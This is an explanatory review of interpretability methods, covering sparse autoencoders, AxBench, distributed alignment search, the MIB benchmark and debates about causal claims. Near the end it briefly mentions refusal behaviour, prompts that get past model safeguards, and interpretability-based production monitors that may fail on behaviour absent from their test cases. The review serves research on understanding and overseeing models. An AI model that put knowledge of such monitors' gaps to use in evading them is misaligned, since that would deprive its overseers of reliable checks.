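Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) gave sparse features a practical test in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the study that also compared circuits for subject-verb agreement. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels matched gender as well as they matched profession. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

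Marks and colleagues found a circuit of 67 sparse features behind the classifier's decisions. They inspected each feature, judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, for example because they promoted female-associated language, and set those to zero. They could not do the same with neurons because hardly any were interpretable. Instead, they used the gender labels of the test set to pick the 55 neurons most responsible for gender information, and set these to their average values. They called the use of these labels an unfair advantage for the neurons, and also picked 55 features the same way for comparison.

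| Classifier | Accuracy on profession (%) | Accuracy on gender (%) | Profession accuracy in the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with test labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features removed, chosen with test labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 features removed, chosen by inspection | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
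| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The ideal accuracy on gender is 50 percent, the same as guessing. Inspecting the features and retraining the classifier nearly matched training on balanced data, without any labels that separate gender from profession. This is strong evidence that people can understand sparse features well enough to act on them. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports comparable accuracy with a different search method that needs fewer features and less computation, so the result doesn't depend on one way of finding the circuit.

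The comparison with neurons is weaker because, as in the subject-verb comparison, the experiment did not test neurons inside the MLP blocks. Comparing equal numbers may also be unfair if gender is spread thinly over several hundred coordinates.

### AxBench

Sparse autoencoders did much worse when the researcher already knew the concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) took 500 concepts from the published labels of sparse features for Google's models Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 texts that contained it, and the Gemma model being tested wrote 72 ordinary responses. The supervised methods learned one direction per concept from these 144 examples, while the sparse autoencoders supplied the feature already labelled with the concept.

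The first task was to detect the concept in new texts. The score was the probability that a method ranked a random text with the concept above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. The second task was to steer the model toward the concept while it answered unrelated instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for fluency and for following the instruction. The steering score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

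| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse feature, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not applicable |

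Difference in means beat sparse features at both detecting and steering concepts, although its training consists of one subtraction. The linear probe detected concepts as well as difference in means but steered worse than sparse features, which again shows that a direction good for detecting a concept may be poor for changing it. The detection scores reveal little about the network's internals, because counting words, which doesn't use the model, scored 0.914.

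Poor labels explain much of the gap in detection. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose the feature, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering didn't improve. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, had more success by matching features to the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and keeping the 50 best matches from each forum. For several forums, steering with these features was about as good as LoRA in AxBench, though behind prompting. However, they kept only concepts for which the autoencoder had a good feature, whereas someone who wants to steer a model usually starts from the concept. Their method also requires labels, and with labels one could compute a difference in means directly.

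AxBench is therefore evidence against using sparse autoencoders for control, and only indirectly against the survey's recommendation. That recommendation concerns behavior that nobody can yet explain, so researchers have no concept to collect examples of.

### Distributed alignment search

A researcher with a specific hypothesis can use distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced. In the survey's example, the hypothesis is that a model adds numbers by adding the tens, adding the ones, and keeping a separate variable for whether to carry a one. For 14 + 7, the ones sum to 11, so the model writes 1 and carries 1. The tens are then 1 + 1 = 2, and the answer is 21. If we switch off only the carry, the tens stay at 1 and the answer should be 11.

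To find the carry in the network, we need a second problem that has none, such as 12 + 5 = 17. The network runs on both, and the experimenter copies part of one layer's activations from the second run into the first:

h_new = h(14 + 7) + PPᵀ(h(12 + 5) − h(14 + 7))

The columns of P are perpendicular directions that together span a subspace. The formula replaces only the part of the activation that lies in this subspace. Before training, the directions are arbitrary, so the answer may still be 21. Training adjusts P, but not the network, to make the predicted answer, here 11, more probable across many such pairs. An answer of 17 would mean that the subspace had transferred the whole second problem. The survey advises using a second problem that differs from the first only in the carry, such as 10 + 1, but that problem can't reveal this failure because its own answer is 11.

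The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new input pairs for which the network gives the predicted answer. It is the usual measure of counterfactual faithfulness, which Mueller and colleagues require for verifying a hypothesis. This kind of search needs a causal hypothesis, suitable pairs of inputs and the right answer for each intervention, which is more than the other methods need. The researcher also had to choose the number of dimensions by hand, until *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns it. A low score doesn't show which part of the hypothesis is wrong.

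Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a small network that receives four objects and determines whether the first two and the last two are both matching pairs or both mismatched pairs. They hypothesized that the network compares the objects in each pair separately and then compares the results. Learned subspaces reached an accuracy of 1.00, whereas the best groups of whole neurons reached 0.60 when found by direct search and 0.73 when chosen for being closest to the learned subspaces. A rival hypothesis, that the network stores only the identity of the first object, scored about 0.5, which is chance, so the training could not make just any hypothesis fit.

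### Whether the learned unit belongs to the network

The main objection to all these methods is that the trained module may not describe the network. It may miss part of the activation, or it may learn the concept on its own instead of finding it in the network.

Missing information is mainly a problem for sparse autoencoders. In Marks and colleagues' study, the reconstruction left out 1 to 15 percent of the variance in the activations. The researchers kept this remainder in their circuits as an uninterpreted component. When they removed it from the residual stream, the model's performance on subject-verb agreement fell sharply, so the features alone did not account for the behavior. Autoencoders specialized for rare concepts can recover some of the variance that a general autoencoder misses. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the job-classifier experiment with these specialized autoencoders,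 and accuracy in the worst group rose from 76.0 to 88.5 percent, although this experiment chose features with labels from the balanced data instead of by inspection.

Supporters of learned units reply that researchers can check them by intervening on the original network. The experimenter computes the change along the learned direction, adds it to the full original activation, including the remainder, and runs the network's own later layers on the result. The learned module then only determines where to intervene. If the output doesn't change, as with the unused third neuron in the toy network, the concept was readable there but not used. This answers much of the objection, but a direction can pass the check and still play no part in the network's ordinary computation.

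*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explained how patching a subspace can change a model's output through a pathway that neither input normally activates. Suppose a coordinate u is 0 on "The key" and 2 on "The keys", but no later layer uses it. Another coordinate, w, is 0 on both inputs, although changing it would change the verb. Replacing u, w or both with their values from "The keys" has no effect. Now take the direction halfway between them, 0.71u + 0.71w. Its value is 0 on "The key" and 1.41 on "The keys". Swapping in the value from "The keys" adds 1 to both coordinates, and the change in w changes the verb.

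Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a real model, using distributed alignment search on sentences in which one of two people receives something. The direction appeared to encode the position of the names, but it lay in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute very little. They also found a direction that did encode the position, and confirmed this by tracing how other components used that direction. Other researchers dispute that dormant pathways explain the first case.

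One way to detect the problem is to compare the effect of the learned direction with that of the whole activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, as long as the output responds roughly linearly. A part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder has an opposing effect. In the example above, the whole has no effect, so the effect of the other diagonal, 0.71u − 0.71w, must cancel that of the first.

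Changing a learned direction often affects the output more than replacing the entire input does. In a test with movie reviews on the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction found by distributed alignment search had three times the effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of this excess to the usual training objective, which keeps rewarding a more probable answer even after the direction has matched the effect of the real input. Training the direction to match that effect removed most of the excess. Interchange intervention accuracy can hide the problem because it counts only whether the answer changed, not the size of the effect.

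The search can also give misleadingly high scores in very large networks. Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks, which should contain no mechanism to find. Accuracy stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layers were orders of magnitude larger than the input. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports accuracies above 80 percent on untrained networks when non-linear maps replace rotations. A high score is therefore stronger evidence of a mechanism if the same search fails on an untrained copy of the network.

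A subspace that the network uses may still not represent what the researcher thinks it does. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT, a 2018 language model, on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found a subspace that seemed to encode whether the first word implies the second, with an accuracy of 1.00. But a second search split it almost perfectly into two parts, each encoding the identity of one word, so the subspace stored the two words rather than the relation between them. The same test did not split the comparisons in the four-object network, which suggests that this network did represent whether two objects match.

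## The shortcomings the survey found in the field, and the work done on them

Researchers could choose more easily between neurons, directions and sparse features if they tested them all in the same way. Mueller and colleagues complain that most studies use their own evaluation and compare a new method only with others that use the same kind of mediator. They also call for new kinds of mediator, networks designed to be easier to understand, and better ways to search for mediators.

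### A common benchmark

The survey's first author, Mueller, also led work with Atticus Geiger on a shared test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). Its four main tasks require a model to work out which of two people receives something, do arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, answer simple multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and answer grade-school science questions. Four of the five models are ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The team trained the fifth to contain a known circuit, so that researchers can check their findings against it.

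One of the benchmark's two tracks scores circuits. A circuit here consists mainly of attention heads, MLP blocks and the connections between them, and everything outside it takes its value from a second input. Faithfulness f is the same ratio as in the subject-verb experiments, with 1 for a circuit that matches the full model. Larger circuits tend to be more faithful, so the benchmark measures f at ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the connections to all of them, and calculates

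distance = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

where k is the share of connections kept. A perfect method scores 0, and random circuits score about 0.7. There is also a score for the area under the curve of f itself. It rewards circuits that favor the right answer even more strongly than the full model does, which can happen when a search leaves out components that work against that answer.

Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best overall. On the sentences about two people, one version had a distance of 0.01 to 0.04 in all four language models, though it scored 0.22 on the harder science questions. Exact interventions on one connection at a time sometimes did worse than this approximation. In the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, the exact interventions scored 0.49 on the same sentences, while the approximation scored 0.02. Exact interventions are so slow that the team ran them on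 fewer examples, which may explain part of the gap. Another likely cause is that the effects of removing single connections don't reliably predict the effect of removing many together.

The other track starts from a hypothesis about how a model solves a task and scores how well a method locates one of the hypothesis's variables in the model. For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that the model works out the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the right answer is the fourth of options A to D in one question and the second of options P to S in another. Swapping the other question's position into the first should change the answer from D to B, while swapping in its letter should change it to Q. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is how often such swaps produce the predicted answer. This track adds RAVEL, a set of prompts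 about the country, continent and language of cities.

The table gives the percentages for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The last two rows are later entries from a competition.

| Method | Position of the right answer | Carrying a one in addition | Continent of a city | Country of a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 77 (91) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) |
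| Neurons | 66 (73) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) |
| Sparse features | 58 (65) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) |
| The whole activation vector | 46 (68) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) |
| Alignment search with a non-linear function | no entry | 53 (65) | 84 (89) | 70 (79) |
| Alignment search with a small non-linear network | 81 (94) | no entry | 83 (89) | 70 (78) |

Of the original methods, alignment search had the best average almost everywhere, as expected, because it alone builds its units to fit the hypothesis. The comparison between neurons and sparse features is more informative because both had the same supervision, with the team training a mask to pick the most useful units. Sparse features did no better than neurons and usually somewhat worse. These neurons were mostly coordinates of the residual stream, whereas the neurons that did well in the 2026 studies were inside MLP blocks.

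This is evidence against using sparse features to verify a hypothesis. But neither the benchmark nor AxBench tests them on behavior that nobody has a hypothesis about, which is where the survey recommends them.

The survey illustrates alignment search with the carried one in addition, but evidence for this variable was weak in Llama 3.1 8B, and the methods did no better than chance in Gemma 2 2B. The models may add in some other way, or they may encode the carried one non-linearly.

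The BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on the benchmark in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight methods from three teams for circuits, but only two methods from one team for causal variables. Some entrants averaged the scores of several attribution methods, and others dropped connections whose effect was positive in some samples and negative in others. Both ideas helped, but there was little room for improvement where older methods already had distances of 0.02 or 0.03. The entry that dropped unstable connections was among the best on most tasks, but it did worse than plain attribution patching on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, with a distance of 0.45 compared with 0.09. So few teams entered that it is hard to say the field has adopted a common benchmark.

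The benchmark measures faithfulness and sparsity. Mueller and colleagues leave generality and selectivity to future benchmarks because these are harder to measure at scale, though the existing one tests both to a limited extent. The private test sentences about two people mildly test generality, since they contain names and objects that are absent from the training data. Half of the RAVEL prompts test selectivity, since they concern an attribute that the intervention should leave unchanged. For example, a method that changes a city's country must not also change its language. However, these prompts cover only three attributes, and the same subspace may affect many things that no prompt mentions.

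### More kinds of mediator

Most work on better mediators looks for single directions within one layer. The survey's main example of what this misses comes from Engels and colleagues, who found that language models represent the days of the week as seven points on a circle. If Monday is day 0, an idealized version puts day k at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Going forward two days is then a rotation of about 103 degrees, and Sunday lies next to Monday. A single direction can't preserve the circle because it flattens it into a line. Along the horizontal axis, for example, Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62. A sparse autoencoder may represent the circle with several separate features, and someone then has to notice that they belong together. Researchers could cluster the features or train autoencoders that activate them in groups, but when the survey appeared, nobody had shown how well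 these methods worked.

The circle still lies in a plane, so alignment search can find it if the researcher allows two dimensions. There is less evidence for units that no flat subspace captures. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) knew of no non-linear causal variable in a pretrained language model when they wrote *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The survey's example of a feature encoded in the length of a vector comes from recurrent networks, an older architecture.

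Units can also span several layers, as in the cross-layer transcoder that Anthropic researchers built in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). A transcoder imitates the computation of an MLP block, whereas an autoencoder rebuilds an activation vector. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the imitated output of that layer's MLP block and all later ones. A concept that persists through ten layers can then be one feature instead of ten. However, the imitation is imperfect, and when it replaced the MLP blocks, the model's most probable next word stayed the same in only about half of cases.

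Mueller and colleagues also propose much coarser units. A researcher could group every component that has a large indirect effect on subject-verb agreement, treat the group as the model's syntax region, and intervene on all of it while the model answers questions. If the answers hardly change, the model may not be parsing the questions and may instead rely on memorized word associations.

### Maps that can fit anything

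The competition's two entries for causal variables extended alignment search to nonlinear maps. One passed the features through tanh, a function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The other also used a small network during training. Accuracy on the continent of a city rose from 75 percent to 84 percent with one entry and 83 percent with the other. Accuracy on the position of the right answer rose from 77 to 81 percent.

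A theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* makes such gains hard to interpret. Sutter and three coauthors proved that an invertible map of unlimited flexibility can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task. They assume that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, and that every layer can lead to every possible output. They also assume that the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to represent the algorithm's variables.

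The reason is roughly that the map can work as a very large lookup table. Each input produces different activations, so given parts of two runs, the map can identify both inputs, look up the answer that the hypothesis predicts, and return an activation vector that makes the network produce that answer. The intervention then succeeds on every pair of inputs, regardless of how the network normally works.

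Experiments on Pythia language models tested this with sentences about two people. The hypothesis was that a model stores the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose the answer. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer non-linear map reached nearly perfect accuracy at every stage, including before the model had any training. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's.

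Linear maps therefore look safer. The dilemma in the title is that a researcher who allows only linear maps is assuming that networks encode information linearly, while one who allows non-linear maps has no principled point at which to stop adding flexibility.

One reply is that a lookup table should fail on unfamiliar inputs, and it did when the names used in testing differed from those used in training. Geiger, Harding and Icard reach a similar position from philosophy, where an old argument holds that any physical system implements any computation if the mapping between them is loose enough. They argue that the best way to explore which mappings to allow is through generalization and prediction. If they are right, current evaluations give generality much too little weight.

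A follow-up makes both linearity and generalization look less secure. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a false mechanism that even a linear search can find. Take a model that writes "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones, and add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. With invented numbers, let the neuron be −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and let a separate direction that controls the verb be −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Now combine the two equally:

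d = 0.71 × gender + 0.71 × number

Replacing the value of d for "man" with its value for "woman" adds about 2 to both parts. The value along the number direction rises from −1 to 1, so the model writes "are". The intervention makes gender appear to control the verb, although the model never uses gender to choose it.

The arithmetic resembles the dormant pathway that Makelov and colleagues described, but here the direction that controls the verb is active in ordinary use, and the search links it to an unrelated concept. Sutter and colleagues found such features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. Testing on new sentences might not expose the error, since both directions may work just as well on them. Comparing the network with an untrained copy might not expose it either, because the copy has no reliable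 direction for controlling the verb. In the gender example, the unaltered model's output reveals the error, because the model writes "is" after "woman". But a false hypothesis that predicts the right answers on ordinary inputs would pass that check.

Arad and colleagues therefore want more evidence that the competition's non-linear features belong to the models. Two results suggest that flexibility alone does not explain the gains. The tanh version did about as well as the version with the extra network. It also did not improve accuracy on the carried one, where a map able to invent a variable could have raised accuracy considerably.

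### Networks built to be understood

Another way to avoid these problems is to train networks whose parts are already understandable. Mueller and colleagues suggest, as the least invasive option, encouraging features to line up with neurons during training. Each neuron would then represent fewer features, so the network would need more parameters or perform worse.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured a similar trade-off in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025). They forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections, and then removed every part that a given task did not need. One task was to close quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the resulting circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies this information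 to the end of the text. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar prediction error.

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of equal ability. Larger models offered a better trade-off between ability and clarity, but the researchers had trouble keeping them understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The method is therefore more useful for studying small models than for replacing large ones. Cammarata's image model, whose last layer became readable after ordinary changes to the architecture, suggests that readability does not always require so much extra computation, but nobody has shown this for a large language model.

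### Searching groups and generating hypotheses

The survey's criticism of search methods is mainly about groups of components. The 131,072 coordinates of Llama 3.1 8B's layer outputs form 2^131,072 possible groups, too many to test one by one. One alternative is to learn a mask, which assigns each connection a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts all the values together to preserve the model's behavior with as few connections as possible. This takes interactions into account, but in the benchmark it was no better than attribution patching with integrated gradients, and it needed too much memory for the larger models. One competition team initialized a mask with quick attribution scores and found good circuits in the two small models it tried.

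Alignment search has a different bottleneck, because someone has to supply the hypothesis. Mueller and colleagues suggest that language models could propose hypotheses for alignment search to test, with each result guiding the next proposal. The closest example from 2026 is Goodfire's neuron study, in which AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons and an intervention then tested those descriptions. Anthropic's auditing experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 is another step in this direction. Neither generates and tests whole algorithms with several interacting variables, as the survey proposes. Automation would also make the problem of flexible maps worse. A system that tries thousands of hypotheses will find some that fit by accident, so it needs stricter tests than a researcher who tries only a few.

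### Claims that outrun their evidence

Better tools would not settle what an experiment entitles a researcher to claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that interpretability papers often claim more than their methods can establish. They use Pearl's three levels of causal question, with refusal as an example:

- Association: a probe can predict from a layer whether the model will refuse. This shows that the information is there.
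- Intervention: changing the layer's activations changes how often the model refuses. This shows an effect on the prompts tested.
- Counterfactual: on one particular prompt that got past the model's safeguards, a given change would have produced a refusal.

Evidence from one level does not support a claim at the next, and even evidence from the right level may fit more than one answer. Many sets of sparse features may fit the same activations about equally well, so a low training error does not show that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts. Likewise, when an experiment changes a model's behavior through one set of components, another set could still have the same effect.

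In a pilot study by Joshi and colleagues of 186 claims from 50 papers, 53.5 percent used language that a reader could take as stronger than the method supports. Under their scheme, "mediates" is an acceptable word for the result of an intervention, while "encodes" and "represents" are stronger claims. The share falls to 47 percent without the cases that rest only on conventional wording, such as "the circuit". Papers on circuit discovery had a higher share, at 64 percent on average, than applied work, at 35 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 classified the claims, and agreement among the seven language models that repeated the classification was moderate. Joshi and colleagues warn against reading the result as evidence that the papers' findings are wrong.

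An experimenter can rerun a neural network on the same prompt with one activation changed, which arguably makes the highest level easier to reach than in medicine. But this only shows the effect of that change on that prompt. It doesn't show that a mechanism is the only one or that it will work the same way on other prompts, and these are the claims that usually matter.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Two human coders checked a larger set of 30 papers and found no such section either. Lin and Liu want authors to state these assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if it failed.

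Other researchers question whether a full causal explanation should be the goal. Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 for a pragmatic approach, in which researchers choose measurable tasks that serve a practical aim and judge methods by their results. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team similarly shifted its focus from fully explaining networks to safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey explains that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text has been easier. Anthropic already uses such translations in production monitors, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to serve as a main defense.

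Joshi and colleagues had replied to the pragmatic argument earlier in the year. They argued that success on a stand-in task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out internal explanations under which a model would pass the task but fail at the goal. Probes built on sparse features, for example, have failed when the data changed. A monitor that works on today's test cases could similarly fail on kinds of behavior those cases don't include.
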